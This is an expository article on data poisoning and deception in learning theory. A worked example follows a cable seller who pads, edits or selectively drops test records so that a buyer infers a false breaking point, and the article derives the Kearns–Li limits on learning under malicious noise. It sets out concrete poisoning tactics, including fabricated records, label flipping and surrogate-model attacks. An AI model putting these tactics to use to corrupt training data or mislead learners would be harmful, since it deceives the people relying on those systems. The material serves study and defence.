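# Learning from adversarially corrupted data: how a deceiver can mislead an inductive learner with false evidence

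## What an inductive learner does and what a deceiver can change

Inductive learning means drawing a general rule from particular cases. An engineer does this with test results, and a spam filter does it with mail that people have already sorted. The rule can only be as good as the cases behind it, so a person who controls some of the cases can lead the learner to infer a false rule without ever stating it.

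Statisticians have studied contaminated data since the 1960s. In learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, this work began in 1985, when the computer scientist Leslie Valiant allowed for an adversary who corrupts some of the examples. Security researchers call such tampering data poisoning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known attack to 2006. It targeted a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

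### The cable records

Suppose a buyer of lifting cable has 1,000 test records for one type of cable, 100 at each of ten standard loads from 0.1 to 1.0 tonnes in steps of 0.1. Each record gives the load and whether the cable broke. The cable actually breaks at 0.5 tonnes and above, but the seller wants the buyer to conclude that it breaks only at 0.6 tonnes and above.

In learning theory, one record is an *example*, a case (the load) with its label (broke or held), and the 1,000 records together are the *sample*. The *target* is the true rule, "breaks at 0.5 tonnes and above". A *hypothesis* is any rule, true or false, that gives every case a label. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) defines a *learner* simply as a mapping from samples to hypotheses. A program, a written procedure, and a person with a settled way of reading test files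 all fit this definition.

The seller is the *deceiver*, an agent who controls part of the sample and intends the buyer to reach a false hypothesis. This intention is not strictly necessary for the mathematics. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) also considered faulty teachers and unreliable transmission equipment, but they analysed a malicious adversary because a guarantee against the worst case also covers accidental errors.

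The *error* of a hypothesis, written ε, is the probability that it gives the wrong label for a new case from the real source. If the buyer's future loads are equally likely to be any of the ten standard ones, the seller's preferred rule has an error of 0.1, because it is wrong only at 0.5 tonnes. Kearns and Li measure error on honest cases even when part of the sample is false, since the seller's changes to the file don't affect the cable.

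### Probably, approximately correct

No learner is guaranteed to find the target exactly from a limited number of cases. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) proposed a weaker standard that learners can meet, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Given enough examples, the learner must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a hypothesis with error at most ε, where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. This must hold for every target in a known set of candidates and for every source of cases.

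Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* why both numbers are necessary. "Approximately" allows for rare cases that may never turn up in the sample, and "probably" allows for an unlucky sample. For example, a run of random cable tests could all use light loads and leave the buyer with no breaks to learn from.

The standard also assumes that each example is drawn independently from the same source that will supply the new cases. Servedio illustrates how this assumption can fail with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. The cable buyer has the same problem if the hoists always carry exactly 0.5 tonnes, because the rule "breaks from 0.6" then has an error of 1, not 0.1.

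Why honest evidence works takes only a short calculation. Let the buyer consider every rule of the form "breaks at this load and above" for the ten loads, plus the rule "never breaks". That makes eleven candidates, ten of them wrong. Each wrong rule mislabels at least one load in ten, so an honest record, drawn at random, agrees with it with probability at most 0.9. The chance that *m* independent records all agree with it is at most 0.9 multiplied by itself *m* times, and the chance that this happens for any of the ten wrong rules is at most

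10 × 0.9^*m*.

With 100 records this comes to less than 3 in 10,000. Almost certainly, then, every wrong rule has at least one record against it.

A deceiver undermines this calculation. Each factor of 0.9 comes from a record drawn honestly from the source. A record that the seller wrote adds no such factor, because the seller can make it agree with any wrong rule they choose.

### What the buyer learns from honest records

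The buyer still needs a way to choose among the candidates. The simplest is *empirical risk minimisation*, which chooses the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples in the sample. An honest file contains 400 records of cables that held, at 0.1 to 0.4 tonnes, and 600 of cables that broke. Counting disagreements gives the following.

| Hypothesis | Records that disagree, out of 1,000 | Error on new cases |
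|---|---|---|
| breaks from 0.3 tonnes | 200 | 0.2 |
| breaks from 0.4 tonnes | 100 | 0.1 |
| breaks from 0.5 tonnes (target) | 0 | 0 |
| breaks from 0.6 tonnes (seller's rule) | 100 | 0.1 |
| breaks from 0.7 tonnes | 200 | 0.2 |
| never breaks | 600 | 0.6 |

The buyer correctly concludes that the cable breaks at loads of 0.5 tonnes or more. The two columns of numbers match because the file has the same even mix of loads as the source. In a random sample, they would match only roughly. The seller's rule disagrees with 100 more records than the target does, and those records, all at 0.5 tonnes, are the only evidence in the file that distinguishes the two rules.

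The buyer's conclusion is limited even if every record is true. No record covers a load of 0.45 tonnes, and the file would be the same if the cable broke at any load from 0.42 tonnes up. The buyer has to make further assumptions to conclude anything about loads between the standard ones.

The buyer has already restricted the search to rules with a single breaking point. Some such restriction is unavoidable. If loads could take any value, a rule that listed every tested load at which a cable broke, and predicted "holds" for all others, would agree with the whole file but miss nearly every future break. Empirical risk minimisation over all conceivable rules gives no basis for choosing the target over this useless rule.

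Researchers usually judge whether a set of hypotheses is restricted enough by its *VC dimension*, a measure of the set's richness named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A set of hypotheses *shatters* a group of cases if, for every way of labelling those cases, some hypothesis in the set gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the set shatters. The set of rules with a single breaking point has VC dimension 1, because its rules can give either label to any one load, but none of them can label the lighter of two loads as breaking the cable and the heavier as not breaking it.

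Richer sets score higher. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, take the concept of a man of "medium build", with a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". Rules of this type are rectangles on a chart of weight against height, and their VC dimension is 4. Blumer and colleagues proved that a set of hypotheses is learnable in the PAC sense, leaving aside computing time, exactly when its VC dimension *d* is finite. Any hypothesis in the set that agrees with the whole sample will then do, provided the number of examples is at least the larger of

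(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8*d*/ε) log₂(13/ε).

For an error of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence, this gives 562 random honest records for a single breaking point, now with loads on a continuous scale, and 2,248 for rectangles. These numbers are enough for any source, and a learner will often need far fewer. A buyer with 1,000 random honest records would have more than enough for the cable.

### What the deceiver can do to the sample

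A seller with access to the file can corrupt it by adding records of tests that never took place, such as "0.5 tonnes, held", or by changing "broke" to "held" in the records of real tests. The seller can also keep every record true and control only which ones reach the buyer, by leaving out the tests at 0.5 tonnes or running extra tests at loads where the results favor the seller.

The *corruption rate* (η) is the share of the sample that the deceiver controls. Kearns and Li write it as β, and *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) uses ε, which denotes error in learning theory. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) defines what a given rate allows under each power. With 1,000 clean records and a rate of 10%, a deceiver who can only add records may add 111, which make up a tenth of the enlarged file.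 One who can only remove records may remove 100, and one who can change records may rewrite 100 in any way. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a deceiver who can change records has both of the other powers.

Often the deceiver controls only the cases or only their labels. In a label-flipping attack, only the labels change. When somebody else does the labelling, the deceiver can control only the cases. Vassilev and colleagues describe this situation in malware detection, where anyone may submit a file to the platforms that collect suspicious software, but antivirus tools label it. An attacker there has to mislead the learner through the choice of files.

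Security researchers call such an attack "clean-label", but the term has two different meanings. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, it typically means an image that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice and still has the right label. Hanneke and colleagues apply it to any example whose label is correct, even if the case never came from the real source. The cable seller who reports only true tests, but selects them, is making a clean-label attack in this wider sense.

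Fabricating data takes little skill where anyone can contribute it. Cinà and colleagues cite a group of extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search.

### What the deceiver knows

The cable seller never states the false conclusion, and so has to predict what the buyer will conclude from the file, whereas an ordinary liar states the conclusion and needs only to be believed. The deceiver's knowledge therefore matters almost as much as the corruption rate.

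The seller made the cable and so knows the target, but may or may not have seen the buyer's clean records. Blanc and colleagues call a deceiver *oblivious* if it must choose a form of corruption before the sample exists, and *adaptive* if it can see the clean sample before choosing how to corrupt it. The standard noise models of learning theory differ in a similar way. Under malicious noise, the deceiver may replace only randomly selected examples, while under nasty noise it sees the whole clean sample and then chooses which examples to replace.

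A deceiver may also know the learner's method. Kearns and Li assume an adversary that knows the target, the source of the cases and the learning program's current internal state, and that has unlimited computing power. Few real deceivers have all of these advantages, but a learner that is safe against this adversary is safe against every weaker one, and its safety does not depend on keeping its method secret. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks with full knowledge "white-box", attacks with little or no knowledge "black-box", and attacks in between "gray-box".

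An attacker who doesn't know a learner's exact method can still mislead it. According to Cinà and colleagues, in most black-box poisoning the attacker gathers similar data, trains a stand-in model, designs false examples against it and then uses them on the real victim. In the same way, a seller who knows how buyers in the trade usually read test files has little need to see this buyer's spreadsheet.

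### What the deceiver wants

Some deceivers want the learner to be wrong as often as possible. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on spam filters in which the attacker supplied spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on this spam began to block legitimate mail and became useless to its owner. Ordinary checks of a model's accuracy usually reveal damage on this scale.

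The cable seller wants something narrower, for the buyer to adopt one particular false hypothesis. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) treats this as the general form of the problem. The attacker first chooses the model the victim should end up with, then looks for examples that will produce it. Any other aim fits this form if the attacker can find a model that serves it. The seller's choice, "breaks from 0.6", is also hard to notice. A buyer who tried the rule on fresh honest tests, spread evenly over the ten loads, would find it right nine times out of ten. It would fail only at 0.5 tonnes, where the cable breaks but the rule predicts it will hold.

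In *targeted poisoning*, the deceiver cares about a single case. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get their own application approved. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) describes a business that plants fake likes and comments so that a social network will show its posts to chosen users, but does not otherwise want to disturb the network. The PAC guarantee does not cover such attacks because it assumes that the training data and the new case are independent, and here the deceiver knows the case and alters the data to suit it.

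Suppose the seller can corrupt just enough records to move the buyer's estimate of the cable's breaking point one step, up to 0.6 tonnes or down to 0.4. If the seller knows which load the buyer will hang next, the seller can move the estimate up when the load is 0.5 tonnes and down when it is 0.4, and the buyer will be wrong in both cases. Hanneke and colleagues therefore count a case as lost if *any* corruption within the deceiver's budget would make the learner wrong about it. By that count the buyer's risk is 0.2, although each corrupted file on its own produces a rule with an error of only 0.1.

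## Deceiving by deduction, by abduction and by induction

A seller who tampers with the test file never tells the buyer at what load the cable breaks, but most people would say the seller deceives the buyer. It is less clear whether the seller also lies, because lying requires making a statement.

### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true, and it is still a lie if nobody believes it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards find him there. The prisoner lied but did not deceive the guards about the hiding place.

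Deceiving people, by contrast, requires actually causing them to have a false belief, normally on purpose and while knowing that the belief is false. A householder can deceive a thief without making a statement, by packing a bag as though for a holiday. A true statement can also deceive, as when an academic with a doctorate books a hotel room as "Dr.", hoping to pass for a wealthier physician.

Several philosophers add that the deceiver must work through evidence. On this view, Andrew deceives Ben if he convinces him that there are vampires in England by writing a book of supposed proof, but not if he produces the same belief by operating on Ben's brain. The cable seller meets this condition, because the buyer infers the false rule from evidence that the seller arranged.

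In 1977 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished eight forms of deception. The deceiver either causes an effect (commission) or allows it (omission), and the effect is one of four: the victim gains a false belief, keeps one, loses a true belief or fails to gain one. A seller who adds false test records gives the buyer a new false belief by commission. If the buyer's clerk has mislaid the tests at 0.5 tonnes, and the seller notices but says nothing, the buyer may form the same false belief through the seller's omission.

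Philosophers dispute part of this list. Critics say that a victim who only loses a true belief, or fails to gain one, is ignorant, not deceived. The difference matters in practice, because a buyer who doesn't know whether the cable holds 0.5 tonnes can test it, while one who is sure that it does will hang the load. Chisholm and Feehan also held that people can deceive without meaning to, which many others deny. The seller acts on purpose, so the cable case counts as deception on either view.

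### Dishonesty in formulas

Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, turned Chisholm and Feehan's forms of deception into eight logical formulas, which leave out the evidence. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compared these and other definitions in modal logic with the conditions that philosophers set, and found that every definition of deception missed at least one condition.

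Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, begin with what the speaker believes and intends, and add the effect on the hearer afterwards. Write *s* for the speaker and *h* for the hearer. Bₛσ means that the speaker believes the sentence σ, Iₛσ that the speaker intends σ to be the case, and Cₛₕσ that the speaker communicates σ to the hearer, in words or by any other means. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A lie is then

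Cₛₕσ ∧ Bₛ¬σ ∧ IₛBₕσ.

The speaker communicates σ, believes that it is false and intends the hearer to believe it. Withholding information is

¬Cₛₕσ ∧ Bₛσ ∧ Iₛ¬Bₕσ.

Here the speaker believes σ, keeps quiet about it and intends the hearer not to believe it.

A half-truth takes more symbols because it involves two sentences, a true one that the speaker communicates (σ) and a false one that the hearer is supposed to infer (δ):

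Cₛₕσ ∧ Bₛσ ∧ IₛBₕσ ∧ ¬BₛBₕδ ∧ BₛBₕ(σ → δ) ∧ Bₛ¬δ ∧ ¬Cₛₕ¬δ ∧ IₛBₕδ.

In Sakama and colleagues' example, John wants to marry Mary. He truthfully tells her that he has a permanent position at a company (σ), and he wants her to believe it. He doesn't think she already expects him to have a stable income (δ), but he thinks she believes that a permanent position brings one (σ → δ). He knows that the company is almost bankrupt, so he believes δ is false, but he doesn't tell her about the company because he wants her to believe δ.

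All three formulas describe attempts. To get from an attempt to a deception, Sakama and colleagues add a causal arrow, where *p* ⇒ *q* means that *q* is a consequence of *p*:

- (*s* lies to *h* about σ) ⇒ Bₕσ
- (*s* withholds σ from *h*) ⇒ Bₕ¬σ
- (*s* tells *h* the half-truth σ to suggest δ) ⇒ Bₕδ

In the second line, a speaker who withholds σ intends only that the hearer not believe it, but the deception succeeds only if the hearer comes to believe that σ is false. Sakama and colleagues thus side with the critics who say that leaving someone ignorant does not count as deceiving them.

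### A false premise and a hidden cause

John's half-truth relies on an inference that Mary makes. *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* (Sakama, 2011) classifies dishonesty by the kind of inference it interferes with. *Deductive dishonesty* leads another agent to deduce a wrong conclusion. Abduction is reasoning from a puzzling fact to something that would explain it, and *abductive dishonesty* keeps another agent from finding the right explanation. Either kind can use lies, withheld information or "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for their truth. *A logical account of lying* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2010) had already distinguished deductive from abductive lies.

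The cable seller could use deduction to deceive the buyer by saying that the cable holds any load below 0.6 tonnes. The buyer, who plans to lift 0.5 tonnes, reasons validly from this claim that the cable will hold. The conclusion is wrong only because the seller's claim is false.

For abduction, suppose that one of these cables has broken in the buyer's yard under a load of 0.5 tonnes, and the buyer wants to know why. The right explanation is that cables of this type break at that load. Before the buyer inspects the cable, the seller files a notch into the broken end. The buyer finds the notch, concludes that this particular cable broke because it was damaged, and orders more of the same type.

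The seller could instead remove the load gauge, so that the buyer never learns how heavy the load was and might find no explanation. This would still be abductive dishonesty, since it keeps the buyer from the right explanation, but it would not be deception in the sense of causing a false belief.

*Framing Deceptive Dynamics in Terms of Abductive Cognition* (Fanti Rovetta, 2020) gives abduction a much larger role and treats deception in general as intentionally misleading other people's hypothetical inferences. It starts from a pattern of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described. Someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The inference is never certain, because many hypotheses could explain the same fact. People choose among them from a few clues, often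 in a hurry, and a deceiver can plant those clues.

Fanti Rovetta takes the conditions for success from Barton Whaley, a theorist of military deception. The victim must notice the planted clue, find it relevant, form the intended hypothesis and overlook whatever doesn't fit. In the yard, the buyer has to look at the broken end, think the notch matters, know that a notch weakens a cable, and miss the fresh metal filings on the ground.

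The account fits the notch very well. It can also cover the seller's plain lie, if the buyer believes the claim because the seller's honesty seems the best explanation for it. A buyer who reads test records forms a hypothesis too, so in a broad sense all three routes manipulate hypotheses. But this broad sense leaves out how a buyer with a thousand records chooses between hypotheses. No single record is surprising or needs explaining, and the choice depends on how many records each rule gets wrong.

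### Changing the examples

Sakama's two cases do not include a victim who generalises from examples. The definition in this section extends them to one who does.

Sakama and Inoue (2009) describe a typical induction task in logical terms, where the learner has background knowledge *K* and examples *E*. A hypothesis *H* *covers* the examples if it is consistent with *K* and the two together entail *E*. Researchers often divide the examples into positive ones, which *K* and *H* must entail, and negative ones, which they must not contradict. For the cable, the positive examples are the tests in which it broke and the negative examples are those in which it held. The buyer's background knowledge is that the cable has a single breaking point. The target covers the whole honest file, but the seller's rule fails to cover the 100 breakages at 0.5 tonnes.

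Abduction, which explains a single event, can have the same logical form as induction. The notch, together with what the buyer knows about steel, entails that the cable would break early. The usual distinction is that abduction ends in a particular fact, here about one damaged cable, while induction ends in a rule that applies to every cable of the type.

In a 2012 talk that Heidenreich reports, Sakama described how a deceiver changes the evidence when the evidence consists of statements. To argue for something that its knowledge *S* does not support, an agent leaves out some of what it knows (*R*), adds some disinformation (*A*) and argues from the result, (*S* \ *R*) ∪ *A*. The agent lies if *A* contains anything it believes to be false, bullshits if *A* contains only things it neither believes nor disbelieves, and withholds information if *A* is empty.

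Removing and adding are also the deceiver's basic powers over a sample. The same expression therefore works for examples, with the honest sample *E* in place of the agent's knowledge. One difference is that the added examples may be true, as when the seller runs extra tests at convenient loads. Let *L*(*E*) be the hypothesis that the learner returns from the sample *E*. A deceiver *s* attempts to deceive a learner *h* by induction into accepting the hypothesis *H* when:

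1. *s* believes that *H* is false and intends *h* to believe it (Bₛ¬*H* ∧ IₛBₕ*H*);
2. *s* does not communicate *H* itself (¬Cₛₕ*H*);
3. *s* turns the honest sample *E* into *E*\* = (*E* \ *R*) ∪ *A*, and *h* learns from *E*\*;
4. *s* believes that *L*(*E*\*) = *H*, although *L*(*E*) is something else.

The attempt succeeds if learning from *E*\* causes *h* to believe *H*. For a program, returning *H* is enough to count as believing it. The definition also includes the evidence that Heidenreich found missing from the eight formulas, because the changed sample leads the learner to the false hypothesis.

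Suppose the seller adds 101 invented records to the buyer's file, each reading "0.5 tonnes, held". The file now contains both results at the same load, so no rule with a single breaking point fits every record. A buyer who allows for some faulty records will use empirical risk minimisation instead. The target disagrees with 101 records and the seller's rule with only 100, so the buyer concludes that the cable breaks from 0.6 tonnes. The invented records make up about 9% of the enlarged file. If the seller can rewrite records, changing 51 of the breakages at 0.5 tonnes to "held" is enough, because the target then disagrees with 51 records and the seller's rule with 49.

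The fourth condition distinguishes this from a half-truth. John relies on an implication that Mary already accepts, but the buyer doesn't believe that any one record implies the rule. The half-truth formula could be made to cover this case by letting σ stand for the entire file and supposing that the buyer believes "if this is the file, the cable breaks from 0.6". But that one implication would then hide everything the seller has to work out about how the buyer learns.

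### How the three routes differ

| | Deduction | Abduction | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable story | The seller says that the cable holds any load below 0.6 tonnes | The seller files a notch into a broken cable | The seller pads the test file |
| Where the falsehood lies | In a premise | In the explanation of one event | In the general rule, and sometimes in the examples |
| Is a false assertion necessary? | No, as half-truths show, though this story uses one | No | No, if the seller only selects true records |
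| What the deceiver must know | Which premises the buyer will accept | Which clues the buyer will notice and follow up | How the buyer learns, and roughly what else is in the file |
| What undoes it | One counterexample | A clue that does not fit | Enough honest records, or finding the false ones |

A deceiver can predict the hearer's conclusions most easily when relying on deduction. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, every agent believes that the other agents reason by the same rules, so a speaker only has to guess which premises the hearer holds.

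Abduction has no such common rules. According to Fanti Rovetta, the deceiver must know the victim's background knowledge and skills, because a clue the victim cannot interpret is useless or even harmful to the plan. The deceiver must also predict what the victim will check next. Any hypothesis has infinitely many implications, but a person draws only a few of them, and only those have to look right. If the buyer is likely to inspect other cables from the same delivery, the seller needs to notch some of those too.

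Inductive learners can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose the seller removes all 100 records at 0.5 tonnes and adds nothing. The target and the seller's rule now agree with all the remaining 900 records, so counting disagreements cannot distinguish them. One buyer might take the lowest load with a recorded breakage as the breaking point and wrongly conclude that it is 0.6 tonnes. A more cautious buyer might assume that the cable breaks at every load above the heaviest one it has held. That load is 0.4 tonnes, so this buyer correctly treats 0.5 tonnes as unsafe. The seller therefore has to know how the buyer generalizes from the records.

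The three deceptions also fail in different ways. If the seller has claimed that the cable holds any load below 0.6 tonnes, a single breakage at 0.5 tonnes proves the claim false. A padded file can still mislead the buyer after many such breakages. If the seller adds 111 invented records, the most that a corruption rate of 10% allows, the target conflicts with 111 records and the seller's rule with 100. The buyer would need 12 more honest breakages at 0.5 tonnes before the target conflicted with fewer records than the seller's rule, which would take 120 new tests spread evenly over the ten loads.

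An explanation like the notch can be even harder to dislodge, because the victim may have no reason to look further. Fanti Rovetta cites the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, who warned against ruling out deception for lack of evidence, since a well-planned deception leaves little evidence within easy reach. The deception in the padded file is easier to spot. At 0.5 tonnes the file shows 100 cables that broke and 111 that held, while at each of the other loads the cables either all broke or all held. A buyer who only counts disagreements will miss this, but one who looks at the results load by load will probably wonder what happened at 0.5 tonnes.

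### Is a fabricated record a lie?

Padding the file might seem to be just lying 101 times, since each invented record describes the cable holding in a test that never took place.

This is right for a seller who openly hands over the file. Communication in the logic of Sakama and colleagues can take any form, so each invented record fits their formula for a lie. They also prove that a lie combined with a statement the speaker sincerely wants the hearer to believe is a lie, so one invented record among a thousand true ones makes the whole file a lie. The file is also a lie under the traditional definition, since people can lie in a published report or on a tax return.

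However, the seller can also deceive the buyer without lying, by secretly slipping false records into the buyer's own archive. Under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speakers make a statement only if they intend their audience to recognise that they meant the words in their standard sense. The seller hopes the buyer will never think of the seller at all, so planting the records is not a statement to the buyer and therefore not a lie.

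The seller might also tamper with the buyer's load gauge so that it reads 0.5 tonnes when only 0.4 hang from the cable. The buyer's own tester then writes "0.5 tonnes, held" in good faith. The record is false, but nobody has asserted anything they believe to be false. Ismail and Attia, in *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion*, propose a definition of misleading that covers such cases. A source of information, which may be a sensor, misleads someone when it conveys something that, combined with what that person takes for granted, suggests a false conclusion. Here the tester takes for granted that the gauge is accurate, so its reading suggests the wrong load.

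The seller can best answer the charge of lying when they have only removed records from the file, because all 900 remaining records are true and the seller believes them all. If the seller gives this file to a buyer who takes the lowest recorded breakage as the breaking point, the deception works much like a half-truth. Sakama and colleagues advise dishonest agents never to lie when a half-truth would achieve the same thing, partly because the punishment is likely to be lighter if they are caught. A seller who knows how the buyer reads test files therefore has a reason to remove records rather than lie. *Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic* (Sakama, 2021) lists deception by truthful telling as a separate type, alongside lying, bluffing and omission.

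Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* explains why true information can mislead. In classical deduction, a missing premise can only leave the hearer with fewer conclusions. But people also reason by default, drawing conclusions they would withdraw if they knew more. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird, but not that Tweety is a penguin, will probably conclude that Tweety can fly. Induction has the same weakness, because the next record can always change the best rule. If the buyer picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, a seller who only selects among true records cannot make the target lose, because the target agrees with all of them. The seller can succeed only if another rule ties with the target and the buyer chooses that rule.

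A critic could answer that handing over a test file implies that it is complete. If the seller says "these are all the tests", that is a lie. If the seller doesn't say this, whether handing over a selected file is a lie depends on the definition of lying. Some philosophers count any statement made with the intention to deceive as a lie, even a true one, and they would count this too. But calling it a lie doesn't help the buyer, who could check all 900 records and find nothing wrong with any of them.

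## Why a small share of false examples can defeat every learner

A buyer who reads the padded file load by load finds both results at 0.5 tonnes, and so knows that some of those records are false, but may be unable to tell which ones from the file. If the deceiver has written enough false records, neither a better method nor a longer file will help.

### Malicious noise

The standard model of this situation is Valiant's *malicious noise*. Examples arrive one at a time, and with probability 1 − η each is an honest draw from the source, labeled by the target. With probability η, the deceiver chooses both the case and its label. The learner never finds out which examples came from the deceiver, and its error is measured only on new, honest cases.

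A seller who adds 100 invented records to 1,000 genuine ones controls 1/11 of the resulting 1,100 records, or about 9.1%. In the model the exact number would vary by chance, but round numbers make the argument easier to follow.

### Two cables, one file

Kearns and Li used what they call the method of induced distributions to prove their limit on learning. An induced distribution is the mixture of examples that reaches the learner, some from the honest source and some from the deceiver. They constructed two situations with different targets and different deceivers but the same induced distribution.

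In the first situation, the cable breaks at loads of 0.5 tonnes or more. The 1,000 genuine tests include 100 breakages at 0.5 tonnes, and the seller adds 100 false records reading "0.5 tonnes, held". In the second situation, the cable breaks only at 0.6 tonnes or more. The genuine tests include 100 at 0.5 tonnes in which the cable held, and a competitor who wants the cable to look weak adds 100 false records reading "0.5 tonnes, broke".

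| Records in the file | If the cable breaks from 0.5 tonnes | If the cable breaks from 0.6 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results at the other nine loads | 900, all genuine | 900, all genuine |
| 0.5 tonnes, broke | 100, all genuine | 100, all invented |
| 0.5 tonnes, held | 100, all invented | 100, all genuine |

The two files are identical, so the buyer must draw the same conclusion from both. Any fixed rule predicts either "breaks" or "holds" at 0.5 tonnes, and that prediction is wrong in one of the two situations. Since a tenth of new loads are 0.5 tonnes, the buyer's error in that situation is at least 0.1.

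This argument holds however the buyer reasons, even for a learner with unlimited computing power that can use any form of hypothesis. More records don't help either, because they follow the same probabilities in both situations. Each new record has a 9/11 chance of being a correct result at another load, a 1/11 chance of reading "0.5 tonnes, broke" and a 1/11 chance of reading "0.5 tonnes, held". More records would only let the buyer estimate these probabilities more precisely.

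The general formula follows from the same balance. Suppose two targets disagree about cases that make up a share ε of the honest source. Honest examples of those cases make up (1 − η)ε of what the learner receives, and the deceiver can match them with false ones if it has the same share:

η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε), or equivalently ε = η/(1 − η).

With ε = 0.1 the rate is 0.1/1.1, the same 9.1% as before. A deceiver with a higher rate can still produce the tie by supplying honest examples in place of the false ones it doesn't need. So no learner that returns a fixed rule can guarantee an error below ε once the corruption rate reaches ε/(1 + ε).

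Kearns and Li's construction is a little more elaborate because their learner can request positive and negative examples separately, and the deceiver has to fool it on both requests. They use two targets and four cases: one that both targets label positive, one that both label negative, and, for each target, one that it alone labels positive. When the learner requests a positive example, the deceiver's false example is the case that only the wrong target labels positive. When it requests a negative one, the false example is the case that only the true target labels positive. The two cable rules don't provide four such cases, since every load that breaks the stronger cable also breaks the weaker one. But when positive and negative examples come in a single mixed file, the deceiver needs only one case on which the targets disagree.

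The theorem applies to learners that must succeed against every deceiver with only the file as evidence. A real buyer might find one of the two situations more believable than the other, which is a good reason to ask who handled the data. If only the seller had access to the file, the competitor could not have forged it, and the buyer should distrust the records that say "held". A few tests that no deceiver could tamper with would also show which situation is real.

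### Why so few records are enough

The limit is low because the deceiver can concentrate all its false records on a single case. Suppose instead that a careless clerk wrote down the wrong result in 9.1% of the tests, at random. Only about nine of the 100 records at 0.5 tonnes would be wrong, leaving a large majority correct. Even if the clerk got 40% of results wrong, the correct result would still have a majority at every load in a long enough file. Kearns and Li cite work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showing that learners can cope with random mislabelling at any rate below one half. The seller's 100 false records do more harm than the clerk's 400 because they all concern the same load.

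With honest data, the learner can also make its error as small as required by collecting more examples, but malicious noise imposes a minimum error that no amount of data can reduce. Valiant suspected from his early results that learning might be feasible only at very low rates of corruption, and Kearns and Li regarded their theorem as partly confirming this.

The minimum error is roughly equal to the corruption rate, so a deceiver who controls 1% of the examples can make a good learner wrong about only 1% of new cases, or slightly more. That error rate may be harmless in a spam filter, but a buyer who is wrong about one load in a hundred will eventually drop something.

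### Counting disagreements is as good as any fixed rule

Empirical risk minimisation, the buyer's method of counting disagreements, keeps the error down to this floor. Suppose the file contains *n* records and the deceiver wrote a share η of them. The target can disagree only with false records, so it disagrees with at most η*n* records. The chosen rule disagrees with no more records than the target does. Even if all the records it disagrees with are genuine, it is wrong on at most η*n* of the (1 − η)*n* genuine records, a share of η/(1 − η). With 100 invented records among 1,100, the chosen rule can be wrong about at most 100 of the 1,000 genuine ones.

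Under malicious noise, the genuine records are still a random sample of the source, so a rule's error on them is close to its error on new cases, provided there are enough of them relative to the VC dimension of the hypotheses. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, credits Kearns and Li with showing that η/(1 − η) is the lowest error achievable with fixed rules, and that empirical risk minimisation achieves it.

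At lower corruption rates, the learner doesn't have to find the best rule. Kearns and Li proved that when the corruption rate η is below ε/4, where ε is the allowed error, any rule that disagrees with at most ε/2 of a large enough sample is accurate enough. If ε is 0.1, η must be below 2.5%. The target then disagrees with less than 2.5% of the records on average, while a rule with an error of 0.1 disagrees with at least 9.75%, even if every false record agrees with it. A learner that accepts only rules that disagree with at most 5% of the records will therefore almost certainly accept the target and reject every rule that is too inaccurate.

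Near the limit the learner needs far more examples, because the true and false records at the disputed load almost balance and it has to detect a small difference between them. Write Δ for the gap between the actual corruption rate and ε/(1 + ε). In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, proved that any learner needs on the order of

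ε/Δ² + *d*/Δ

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the VC dimension. If the gap shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, the first term grows a hundredfold.

Computing time can be a further obstacle. A buyer with eleven candidate rules can check them all, but a learner with a rich set of hypotheses may have no quick way to find one that disagrees with few examples. Kearns and Li studied rules that require several yes-or-no attributes to have particular values. They proved that a fast learner that used such rules and tolerated corruption close to the limit would provide a fast method for the set cover problem, much more accurate than any known at the time. In that problem, each set has a weight, and the goal is to find the collection with the lowest total weight that includes every item on a list.

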